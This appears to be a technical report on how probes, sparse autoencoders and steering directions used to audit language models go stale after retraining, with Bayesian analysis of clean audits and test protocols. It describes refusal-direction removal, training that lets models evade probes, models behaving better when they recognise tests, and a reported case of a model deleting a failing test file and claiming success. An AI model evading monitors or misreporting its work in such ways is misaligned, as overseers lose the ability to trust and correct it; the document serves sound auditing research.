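|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

In the smaller model, steering towards the correct answer repaired 3% of errors at step 1,000 and 80% at step 8,000. But in another set of trials, a probe found the correct answer in about 23% of the model's errors at both checkpoints, hardly better than choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt. In the larger model, the share of errors repaired by steering rose more gradually, from 13% to 46% and then 87%.

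Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted new probes at each checkpoint and used different layers, so these experiments don't test whether directions from an earlier checkpoint still work. Better directions or a better choice of layer could explain part of the improvement.

Their results also show why an auditor should count the right answers that steering spoils as well as the errors it corrects. At step 8,000, steering with the probe's target corrected 56 of the smaller model's errors, but the model's overall accuracy fell from 25.5% to 23.8%. Steering must therefore have spoiled about 63 of the 102 answers that were originally right. At the final checkpoint, the same method raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

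### Changes during post-training

Post-training also changes what directions do in much larger models. When Anthropic studied why some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more or less common during the post-training of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that steering with the same feature often had different effects at different stages. It found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in how strongly the feature fired. An auditor therefore can't tell from a feature's activity alone whether it still influences behaviour in the same way.

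The system card gives no figures for this finding, so it is unclear how many effects weakened, grew or reversed. Some of the change might also come from the sparse autoencoder, because Anthropic trained it on a single post-training snapshot and the resulting vectors may fit other snapshots less well.

Reusing the same steering strength after retraining can also mislead an auditor. In Claude Mythos Preview, the same feature could encourage misbehaviour at a moderate strength and cause refusal at a higher one. If retraining lowers the strength at which refusal begins, a setting that used to encourage misbehaviour could cause refusal, even though the direction still represents the same concept.

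*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, using released OLMo checkpoints. It reports that the refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning was closely aligned with the final model's direction, and that the models refused nearly all the test prompts at every post-training checkpoint. But removing the direction reduced refusals much less after supervised fine-tuning than at later checkpoints. An auditor who compared only the directions and the models' ordinary behaviour would have missed this change. The checkpoints differ in both data and training method, so the comparison can't show which caused the change.

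The post-training method probably affects whether a steering direction keeps its effect. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests using ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a form of preference training. In each model, all three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, each to a different direction. The directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from training on reasoning.

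The effect of steering also depended on the type of retraining. In Gemma 2 9B, steering towards refusal at the layers with the largest refusal directions cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points after training on reasoning, but by only 8 points after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at a strength of 5 lowered accuracy on a set of general knowledge questions from 31.5% to 24.5% after training on reasoning, and from 35.5% to 16.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning was often failing to give a usable answer.

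Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training method, but ORPO also used different prompts, so its results may partly reflect the data. The measurements are also somewhat noisy, since 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma checkpoint. The experiments don't test old directions on new models, but they suggest that an auditor may need to choose the layer and strength again after each kind of post-training.

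### Detecting, steering and removing

An auditor can test a direction in three ways:

| Test | What the auditor does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Checks whether v·h separates examples with and without the concept | The activations contain information related to the concept |
| Steer | Adds αv to h and measures behaviour | Pushing along v is enough to change the behaviour |
| Remove | Replaces h with h − v(v·h) and measures behaviour | The behaviour depends at least partly on the component along v |

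A direction can pass the detection and steering tests but fail the removal test. Suppose the model's behaviour depends on a concept's strength along a direction c, and the auditor's direction v is at an angle θ to c. Adding αv moves the activation by α cos θ along c, so the auditor can compensate for a poor angle by increasing α. The auditor can't compensate this way when removing v. If the activation has strength s along c, removing v takes away only s cos²θ and leaves s sin²θ.

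The next table shows the consequences, using the same round clouds and initial separation of 2.5 as in the earlier calculation for rotated probes.

| Angle between v and c | AUC | Strength needed for the original steering effect | Share of the concept left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.96 | 1.0 times | 0% |
| 30° | 0.94 | 1.2 times | 25% |
| 45° | 0.89 | 1.4 times | 50% |
| 60° | 0.81 | 2.0 times | 75% |

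A steering direction that is 45° away from the model's own direction for a concept still detects the concept fairly well and can steer the model if the push is somewhat stronger, but removing it leaves half the concept in place. The angle can be large even before retraining, because a direction calculated by subtracting activations on one set of prompts from those on another includes anything else that differs between the two sets, such as length or tone. Retraining can then increase the angle.

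Removal can also fail because the model has another way to produce the behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, demonstrated this by removing the refusal direction from the weights of five chat models, completely in three Llama models and partially in the other two. They changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W − a·vvᵀW

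where a is 1 for complete removal and smaller for partial removal. They then trained the edited models further, in one set of runs by supervised fine-tuning on general instructions and in another by reinforcement learning from human preferences.

| Model | Refusals originally | After removal | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
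| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained a refusal. Reinforcement learning undid 2%. Glass and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings differed.

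Further training hardly restored the old direction, reversing 0.4% of the weight edit on average and never more than 0.79%. The Llama models are the clearest evidence that refusal can return without the old direction, since their edited weights could no longer write anything along it.

The experiment probably overstates how often ordinary retraining creates such a route. The edited models could no longer refuse in the usual way, so training on any example with a refusal pushed them to develop another way to refuse. Ordinary retraining doesn't put that pressure on an unedited model. But if retraining did create another route for test awareness, an auditor could remove the old direction completely and still be studying a model that recognises the test.

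## How does a stale tool produce a clean audit, and what is that audit worth?

Probes, dictionaries, verbalizers and steering directions can all stop tracking a concept after a developer retrains a model. Sometimes this makes the audit look better, because a tool that misses more of a problem raises fewer flags. A successful fix would also lead to fewer flags.

### From falling scores to an all-clear

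Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 transcripts from a flawed model, and three of them contain deception. The auditor's probe catches 57% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The share of transcripts that it flags is

flag rate = recall × share with the problem + false-positive rate × share without it

On average, the probe flags 1.7 of the three deceptive transcripts and 10 of the other 997. Reviewers read the twelve or so flagged transcripts, discard the false alarms and confirm one or two cases of deception.

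The developer then retrains the model. It deceives as often as before, but its activations have shifted, so the probe's recall falls from 57% to 9%, as in the earlier example of a shift past the threshold. The false-positive rate falls to about 7 in 100,000. The next 1,000 transcripts again include three deceptive ones, but the expected number of flags is now 0.3. In about 70% of such audits, the probe flags nothing. The auditor correctly reports that flags have fallen by 97% but wrongly concludes that deception has become rarer.

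Most of the missing flags were false alarms, so the fall in flags is poor evidence about deception but better evidence about the probe. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest transcripts, the chance of no false alarms among 997 of them would be less than 1 in 20,000. An auditor who records only confirmed cases misses this evidence, because a fall from one or two cases to zero looks like an ordinary success.

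The update from v0.1 to v0.2 of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B followed this pattern. Recall halved, and Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value.

Reviewing the flags can't correct this error. When Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during training, a Claude-based system grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the clusters in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. Anthropic's researchers then read the most concerning of the remaining clusters. These steps make it practical to search many transcripts, but they can only remove flags. If a stale feature doesn't cross its threshold on a transcript, nobody reviews that transcript.

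### Three explanations for fewer flags

If an audit tool raises fewer flags after a model is retrained, there are three possible explanations. The problem may be gone, it may persist while the tool misses it, or the model may still have the problem but no longer show it on the auditor's test inputs. Each pair of explanations takes a different observation to tell apart.

| Explanations to separate | What the auditor can do | Result that decides between them |
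|---|---|---|
| Problem gone, or tool misses it | Run known examples of the problem through the new checkpoint and score them | If the tool misses most of them, its silence is no evidence that the problem is gone |
| Tool misses it, or inputs no longer provoke it | Read transcripts that the tool didn't flag | If they contain the problem, the tool missed it |
| Problem gone, or inputs no longer provoke it | Use different inputs, such as less recognisable tests or transcripts from real use | If the problem reappears, retraining didn't remove it |

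Known examples are necessary because a detector that rarely flags anything can have the same low rate of false alarms as a good one. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) studies language models that check reasoning for errors. After reading about an earlier audit and repair, the models raised fewer false alarms. A second test, on 929 pieces of reasoning known to be incorrect, showed that they had become more lenient, with no clear improvement in telling good reasoning from bad. The leniency was useful in that experiment, since the average of the detection rate and the rate of correct passes rose.

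Reading unflagged transcripts is a slow way to find a rare problem. In the example, an auditor who read 100 of the 1,000 transcripts at random would have only a 27% chance of finding any of the three deceptive ones. Some problems also don't show in the text. In one test of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis-line resources. Nothing it wrote suggested that it recognised a test, but an activation verbalizer described the model as "being systematically evaluated against a rubric". To detect this, the auditor would need another internal tool, preferably one fitted to the new checkpoint.

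The third explanation is plausible because models can behave better when they recognise a test, as Anthropic's steering experiment suggested. An auditor could check for this with a probe for test awareness, but that probe can also go stale. If it does, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model did not recognise the tests and that its good behaviour is therefore representative of its behaviour in real use.

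More than one explanation can be true at once. In the reinforcement learning run that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied, for example, refitting the probe prevented only about half of the accuracy loss.

### The value of a clean audit

To calculate what a clean audit is worth, suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed. A flawed model shows the problem in three of the sampled transcripts and a sound model in none. The tool flags each of the three with a probability equal to its recall, independently of the others. Reviewers discard every false alarm and keep every true flag. The chance that a flawed model passes the audit is then

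m = (1 − recall)³

and by Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is flawed after a clean audit is

P(flawed | clean) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

| Condition of the tool | Chance of at least one flag if the model is flawed | Chance that the model is flawed after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Working, recall 57% | 92% | 0.9% |
| Stale, recall 9% | 25% | 7.7% |
| Even odds of working or stale | 58% | 4.4% |

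With the working tool, a clean audit cuts the chance of a flaw by more than a factor of ten. With the stale tool, it hardly changes the auditor's initial estimate. The last row averages the two values of m. Averaging the recalls to 33% and cubing the resulting miss rate would wrongly give 3.2%, because the tool is either working on all three transcripts or stale on all three. If it misses one, it is more likely to miss the others.

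A clean audit is also very weak evidence about whether the tool is stale. If the auditor starts with even odds that it is, a clean audit raises the probability only to 52%, because most models are sound and pass whether or not the tool is stale. But if the model is flawed, there is a 90% chance that the audit was clean because the tool was stale.

Whether 4.4% is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of a flaw are at most 1 to L. With L = 100, the limit is just under 1%, so 4.4% is too high. A clean audit from a tool known to work barely meets that limit. If the tool might be stale, the auditor has to be at least 98% sure that it still works.

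An auditor can also calculate an upper limit on how common the problem is without choosing an initial probability. Kaur notes that if 520 independent tests find no harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%. With an imperfect tool, this limit applies to the rate of flags, so the auditor has to divide it by the tool's recall to get a limit on the rate of the problem, which is 1.0% with the working tool and about 6% with the stale one.

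### What the calculation assumes

The three deceptive transcripts may not be independent. If they come from the same scenario, the tool may flag all of them or none. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests in each related group and ρ is the correlation within it. Three perfectly correlated transcripts therefore count as one, and a clean audit leaves a 4.6% chance of a flaw with the working tool and 9.2% with the stale one. Correlation can weaken an audit with a working tool about as much as a 50% chance that the tool is stale.

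A flawed model may also hide its flaw from the auditor. If it has an even chance of recognising the audit and behaving well throughout, a clean result from the working tool still leaves a 5.7% chance that the model is flawed. Testing the tool on known examples wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the tool would pass.

Collecting more transcripts helps only if the stale tool still detects some deception. With a recall of 9%, the auditor would need 27 deceptive transcripts to get the assurance that the working tool provides with three. If there is a 50% chance that the tool detects nothing, no number of transcripts can bring the chance of a flaw below 5.3%.

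Retraining most directly threatens assumptions about a tool's recall, which is how often it detects a problem that is present. Kaur recommends measuring this rate on a reference model known to have the problem. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models, but almost none report the detection rate, and without it nobody can tell how much evidence a clean result provides. Kaur analyzes attempts to provoke harmful outputs and leaves interpretability evidence to future work. The same reasoning applies to a probe, but recall measured before retraining may overstate the probe's recall afterwards.

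### When several tools agree

Auditors often use several tools in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes how to calculate what a second reviewer adds. It is the chance of catching a fault that the first reviewer missed:

contribution = 1 − P(both miss) / P(first misses)

If the two always miss the same faults, the contribution is zero, no matter how good each is alone. The paper applies this to AI systems that audit other AI systems. In its numerical model, an outside auditor from the same model family as the audited system catches and reports 8.9% of missed faults in three of four fault classes, and 90% in the fourth. These figures follow from assumed parameters, so they illustrate the effect of shared weaknesses but don't measure it.

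Suppose the auditor in the deception example uses three tools. Each has a 50% chance of being stale, with a recall of 57% if it works and 9% if it is stale. None raises a flag.

| How the tools fail | Chance that the model is flawed after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| Each goes stale independently and misses different transcripts | 0.8% |
| They go stale together but miss different transcripts | 2.3% |
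| They go stale together and miss the same transcripts | 4.4% |

In the last row, three tools are worth no more than one. Tools fitted to the same old checkpoint probably fall between the last two rows, because a single retraining run changes the activations that all of them read. Duan's repair experiment gives some evidence of this. Across three kinds of fine-tuning, privacy probes needed repair in 51 of 54 comparisons before and after an update, while refusal-compliance probes needed it in 9 of 54. If an auditor had relied on several privacy probes, all of them could easily have needed repair at once.

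Tools built by different methods may not fail independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites a software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of the same program sometimes failed together. It argues that engineers should measure how often supposedly independent systems fail at the same time. An auditor can do this for interpretability tools by running them all on the same known examples from the new checkpoint and counting the examples that every tool misses.

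Different kinds of tool sometimes catch different things. In one training episode, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output described concern about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. The sparse autoencoder showed features for rule-breaking but none for awareness of a grader, perhaps because it was too small to have learned one.

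If Anthropic had relied only on the sparse autoencoder, it would have missed the model's apparent reasoning about the grader. But both tools came from earlier versions of the model, and both could have gone stale if later training had shifted the relevant activations far enough. A newly fitted tool, or a check that doesn't use activations, would provide more independent evidence.

### Retraining a model because a tool flagged it

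A clean audit is most likely to mislead when the developer retrained the model because the same tool had flagged it. The retraining is meant to change the behaviour the tool detects, so it is also likely to change the activations the tool reads. If the flags then disappear, the auditor can't tell from this alone which change removed them.

The auditor also has more reason to suspect a flaw before the audit, because the earlier model had one. Suppose such a fix works half the time, so the initial chance of a flaw is 50% instead of 10%. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is 7.4% with the working tool, 43% with the stale one, and 29% if the auditor thinks the tool is equally likely to be working or stale. If a developer keeps trying new fixes until an audit is clean, and each attempt has these same odds, the final model will still be flawed 29% of the time.

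Training a model on the topic a probe detects can quickly degrade the probe. Bakker and Louizos trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, using a light form of fine-tuning and only 256 examples. Standard probes fitted to the original model lost 8.1 points of performance, while quantisation alone caused no comparable loss. Such training doesn't always degrade a probe, as Duan's refusal-compliance probes showed.

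The risk is much greater if the developer uses the tool's score as a training objective. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the penalty from a frozen probe fell to zero while the model's answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which measures harmfulness from 0 to 1.

Anthropic avoided this direct pressure by never using feature activations as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitoring had uncovered. A weaker pressure can remain if a developer tries several fixes and keeps the one that produces the fewest flags, because this favours both fixes that remove the problem and fixes that happen to make the tool stale. Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor, which would make a lack of flags even weaker evidence.

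### How often staleness hides a problem

A stale tool often raises more false alarms. They at least doubled in ten of Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in only one. With a more lenient threshold, set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, they at least doubled in five and fell by at least half in one. Even safety training increased false alarms. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. An auditor who sees many times more flags than usual will probably investigate.

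Many probes also lose little accuracy when a model is retrained. Tsatsos found only small changes in AUC after distillation and chat training, so an old tool has not necessarily failed.

If the chance of a quiet failure is 1 in 18, as in Shire and Kim's sample, the chance of a flaw after a clean audit in the deception example is 1.3%, only slightly higher than the 0.9% for a tool that certainly works. But one case in 18 is weak evidence about the true rate. Even if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't, the sample would be compatible with a rate of up to about 27%, which would raise the chance of a flaw to 2.8%.

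The quiet failure that Shire and Kim measured was also milder than the invented one. Recall fell from 74% to 37%, so the chance of at least one flag among three deceptive transcripts would fall from 98% to 75%. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw would be 2.7% instead of 0.2%. The clean audit would still be useful evidence of safety, but an auditor who used the old recall would understate the remaining risk by a factor of about fourteen.

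Extra false alarms can also lead to a clean audit if reviewers run out of time. In Shire and Kim's noisiest comparison, from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% and recall from 40% to 79%. On 1,000 transcripts with three deceptive ones, that would produce about 153 flags instead of 11. If reviewers can read only twelve of the flagged transcripts, chosen at random, each deceptive transcript has about a 6% chance of being read, less than with the stale probe that almost never raises a flag. Reviewers would do better to read the highest-scoring transcripts first, because this probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before.

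## How should a tool be tested on a new checkpoint?

The value of a clean audit depends on the tool's recall on the checkpoint under audit, which an auditor can measure directly. The auditor needs examples that contain the target, similar examples that don't, and access to the activations of both the old and the new checkpoint. The steps below use a probe, but they also work for other tools. The auditor can treat a feature's strength as the score for a sparse autoencoder, and count any description that mentions the concept as a flag for a verbalizer.

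### Confirm which model is running

Developers often store a fine-tuned model as an adapter, separate from the original weights. Loading software matches the adapter's weights to the model's by name, and if the names differ, it may skip the adapter's weights without raising an error. The auditor then tests the old model under the new model's name. Every frozen probe appears to still work after retraining, and the mistake can invalidate hours of evaluation before anyone notices.

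To rule out having loaded the old checkpoint by mistake, the auditor can run the same text through both checkpoints and compare the scores they give to possible next tokens. The difference should be clearly larger than rounding error. Probe scores that match to the last decimal place are a warning sign, because even light training changes activations slightly. A difference doesn't prove that the new model is the intended one, so the auditor should also compare the file's checksum with the developer's record.

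Next, the auditor should run the frozen probe on the old checkpoint and check that it reproduces its original results. If the numbers don't match, something other than retraining has changed, such as the chat format, layer numbering or numerical precision. An auditor who skips this step could blame retraining for a fault in the test.

### Run a frozen and a refitted probe on the same examples

The auditor can score held-out examples on the new checkpoint with both the frozen probe and a refitted one. The two probes need the same examples, because otherwise a harder test set could make the frozen probe look stale.

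Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts built from the same template together in either the training set or the test set. Duan also checked that the safety and privacy fine-tuning data did not contain the probes' prompts. A model that has trained on a test prompt may process it differently from a new one.

After retraining, the auditor has to collect new answers from the model and redo any labels that describe its behaviour, such as "the model is lying". Labels that describe only the text, such as "harmful request", stay correct.

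| | Refitted probe works | Refitted probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe works | The old probe still ranks examples well; check its threshold | The refit is probably at fault, for instance because it had too few examples or learned a shortcut |
| Frozen probe fails | The probe is stale, but the model still encodes the concept; repair the probe | The concept may have disappeared or moved, or the labels may be wrong; try other layers and tokens |

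If both probes fail, it helps to fit another probe on the old checkpoint with the same number of examples. If that one works, a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure.

The auditor should decide what counts as working before seeing the results, as Duan did. The test set must also be large enough to show whether the tool meets that standard. With 150 examples of each class and an AUC of 0.95, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.026 on either side, so the test can detect a fall of 0.05 but not one of 0.01.

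### Measure recall at the threshold in use

The auditor should then apply the probe's deployed threshold, unchanged, and count the true and false positives. AUC is a poor substitute because it can stay almost the same while recall at a fixed threshold falls sharply.

How many positives does this take? Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, answer the same question for detectors of contraband. If a detector's true recall is R, it catches all of n independent positives with probability Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that recall is above R, a detector that misses nothing therefore needs at least

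n = log(1 − C) / log R

positives, rounded up. For a recall of 90% and a confidence of 95%, this gives 29. A detector with a recall of exactly 90% would catch 29 out of 29 only 4.7% of the time.

NASA uses the same number in its rules for inspecting metal parts whose fracture could endanger a crewed spacecraft. One approved way to qualify an inspection method is to test it on at least 29 specimens with artificial flaws of a chosen size (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*).

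A single miss weakens the result considerably. According to Gilliam and colleagues, catching 29 of 30 positives supports a recall above 85% with 95% confidence, but a recall above 90% with only 81% confidence. The auditor can use the same calculation to find how many positives are needed to support 90% recall despite some misses.

| Misses | Positives needed to support recall above 90% with 95% confidence |
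|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

The auditor has to choose the number of positives in advance. Suppose an auditor tests 29 and passes the probe if it catches them all, but after a single miss tests 17 more and passes the probe if it catches 45 of the 46. A probe with a recall of exactly 90% would then pass 7.2% of the time, so the confidence is about 93% instead of 95%.

A good tool will also often fail a test that requires 29 out of 29. A probe with a true recall of 95% passes only 23% of the time.

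A threshold that allows few false alarms also misses many positives, so many useful probes would fail a test that requires high recall. The working probe in the deception example had a recall of only 57%. For such a probe, the auditor should estimate recall and check whether it has fallen. Ten positives are enough to detect a drop from 57% to 9%. If the probe must catch at least three of them to pass, the stale probe passes about 5% of the time and the working one fails about 2% of the time. Reliably detecting a drop from 57% to 44%, which a 30° rotation would cause in the earlier example, takes about 90 positives.

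The audit's conclusion should reflect the uncertainty in recall. If the probe catches 17 of 29 positives, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its recall is above about 42%. In the deception example, a clean audit leaves a 2.1% chance that the model is flawed if recall is 42%, compared with 0.9% if recall is 57%.

These calculations assume independent examples. Thirty positives written as five variants of each of six scenarios contain less information than thirty unrelated ones. If the correlation within each scenario is 0.5, the correction that Kaur describes makes them equivalent to ten independent examples. Catching all thirty then supports only the claim that recall is above 74%.

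The test also needs negatives because, as Koshti and colleagues point out, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. By the same formula, the auditor needs to run the detector on 299 negatives without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%. Negatives are usually much easier to collect than positives.

When NASA can't produce 29 flawed specimens, the guidebook proposes using the strength of each signal as well as whether it crossed the threshold. An auditor could do the same with probe scores. If the scores of positives are normally distributed and average about 2.4 standard deviations above the threshold, ten positives are enough to support 90% recall with 95% confidence. Few strict probes score positives that far above the threshold, and the scores may not be normally distributed, especially if the positives include several kinds of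 deception.

NASA also fixes the size of the flaw before the test, since large flaws are easier to detect. An auditor's positive test cases should likewise be as subtle as the least obvious case the audit has to catch. Catching 29 blatant lies is little evidence that a probe would catch a misleading omission.

### Check what the probe responds to

A frozen probe can pass all these tests by responding to the examples' wording, so the auditor should also run a text-only classifier on the same test set and compare the results.

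Some test sets are much harder than others to solve from wording alone. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used two sets of sentence pairs to study how a small OLMo model represents moral content. In one set, the sentences in each pair differed by a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", and a classifier that used only individual words was right 86% of the time. In the other, both sentences in a pair described the same action, and its moral status depended on context, such as whether someone lied to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The word-based classifier was right only 63% of the time on this second set.

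Reblitz-Richardson then fitted a probe to three types of sentence from the harder set and tested it on a fourth type, which shared almost none of the key words. The probe was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the word-based classifier. An auditor can likewise test a frozen probe on kinds of examples that were absent from its training data.

A giveaway in the prompt is easier to check for. Suppose every positive example for a test-awareness probe contains a tag that marks the conversation as monitored. The auditor can delete the tag and run the probe again, then, as a control, delete a random phrase of the same length instead. If the probe fails only when the tag is deleted, it was probably relying on the tag.

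### Test in the domain and format that retraining changed

Retraining tends to damage a tool most on the subject matter of the retraining data, so the test set should include examples from that domain. The examples should also be in the format people will use with the model. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) gives an example of how much the format can matter.

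They trained models on synthetic documents about invented companies and AI systems. To test whether the models also began to treat unrelated made-up things as real, they used several measures, including a truth probe fitted to the unmodified model. A change in the probe's scores could mean that the model's beliefs had changed or that the probe no longer worked on the retrained model. So they also ran the frozen probe on statements whose truth the training gave the model no reason to doubt, such as translations and facts about cities. The table shows the probe's average AUC on these statements for Qwen3-14B.

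| Model | Statement alone | With a generic system prompt | With the PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.980 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Trained on tagged documents, with the weight update applied at 1.5 times its strength | 0.994 | 0.870 | 0.797 |

PRISM-4 is one of the fictional AI systems in the training documents. In the last row, the probe looked almost perfect when tested on bare statements, but its AUC was below 0.8 with the system prompt closest to the training data. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the average was at least 0.939 in every format.

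The probe was also worse at separating real entities from fictional and made-up ones in the trained Qwen models, where its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65. The check on known statements suggests that staleness doesn't explain all of that fall. The check can't show exactly how much staleness explains, partly because Nutter and colleagues did not compare the frozen probe with a refitted one.

The check was probably also too easy. On the unmodified Qwen model, the probe's AUC was 1.000 on the bare statements but averaged 0.947 when Nutter and colleagues fitted it to three topics and tested it on a fourth. This suggests that the check used statements the probe had trained on, or very similar ones. The check also measured only AUC, but one of their main results is the difference between the average probabilities the probe assigns to real and made-up things. That difference fell from 30.0 to 9.7 percentage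 points, and shrinking scores could cause part of that fall without affecting AUC.

### Test the causal effect if the audit relies on it

The steps so far are enough if the auditor uses a direction only to detect a concept. If the audit relies on steering or removal, the auditor also has to test that effect on the new checkpoint, because a direction that still detects a concept may no longer control the behaviour. The auditor also has to choose the strength of the intervention again.

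A random vector can be a poor control. It may have almost no effect because later layers hardly respond to it, which makes any other direction look important by comparison. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made better controls by running the original model on ordinary chats and taking the difference between activations at two random token positions. The model produces such differences itself, so later layers are more likely to respond to them. These controls had larger effects than random vectors, but the effects were still small.

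### Find positives after training has suppressed the behaviour

All of these tests need positive examples, which may be hard to find if retraining worked. If the model has stopped deceiving, or now does so once in 10,000 answers, the auditor has to get 29 examples of deception from somewhere else.

| Source | What the auditor does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled transcripts | Runs an earlier checkpoint's deceptive answers through the new one | The behaviour really occurred | The new model did not choose the words |
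| Written examples | Writes texts that contain the concept, with matched texts that don't | Cheap, with clear labels | Reading about deception may differ from deceiving |
| Deliberately flawed models | Trains a copy of the new checkpoint to deceive | The model produces the behaviour itself | The extra training changes the model and can make the flaw too easy to find |

Prefilled transcripts are often the easiest to get, because the auditor may already have them from the audit that led to the retraining. But the new model may process a deceptive answer in these transcripts as somebody else's text, or as an odd thing for it to have written. A probe that detects an intention to deceive could then miss that answer, even though the probe would catch real deception by the new model.

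A probe may have low recall on prefilled transcripts because the model being tested didn't write the answers. An auditor can estimate the size of this effect on the old checkpoint, which produced deceptive answers of its own, by comparing the probe's recall on those answers with its recall when the old checkpoint reads another model's deceptive answers. If recall is much lower on the other model's answers, a low result on prefilled transcripts isn't good evidence that the probe is stale. The auditor can also prefill only the first sentence of a deceptive answer and let the new checkpoint continue. If it keeps deceiving, the rest of the answer is deceptive text that it wrote itself.

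Written examples work best when the target is a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or whether personal data is present. They are less convincing for deception or test awareness, which depend on what the model is doing. Even for properties of the text, artificial examples can be unrepresentative. Duan built the high-stakes prompts from matched templates and treats the failure rate on them as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of how often such probes would fail in practice.

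A deliberately flawed model comes closest to a complete test, because the auditor can run the whole audit on it and count how often the audit finds the flaw. But that flaw may be much easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average differences revealed its subject. When the researchers added such a difference to a fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

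An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with fifty prompts. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace of that training.

They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces substantially, even with one part unrelated text to ten parts original data. With equal parts, their agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. But mixing can also weaken the flaw. In the smallest Llama model, it made the false facts noticeably less well established.

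The tools in that study compared two models directly, so the results don't show that a frozen probe would also find such flaws too easily. But it could if the constant trace lies partly along the probe's weight vector. The auditor can check for this by running the probe on the flawed model's answers to neutral questions. If the probe flags those too, it is probably detecting the trace instead of the deception.

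Training a flawed copy of every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Nutter and colleagues instead train a weight update on the base model and add it to the post-trained model, a method they call grafting. Because the update doesn't depend on the post-training, researchers can train it once and add it to later checkpoints. On OLMo 3 checkpoints taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, grafting kept its advantages over training the chat model directly.

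Grafting also did less unrelated damage. Training the chat model directly increased its belief in made-up things, and grafting avoided 68–78% of that increase across the models trained to have hidden habits. However, the intended behaviour was sometimes much weaker in grafted models. Before training to conceal their habits, the grafted Llama models scored an average of 42.5 out of 100 for showing the behaviour, compared with 74.6 for directly trained models and 27.2 for the unmodified one. An auditor therefore has to confirm that a grafted model misbehaves before counting a missed flag against the tool.

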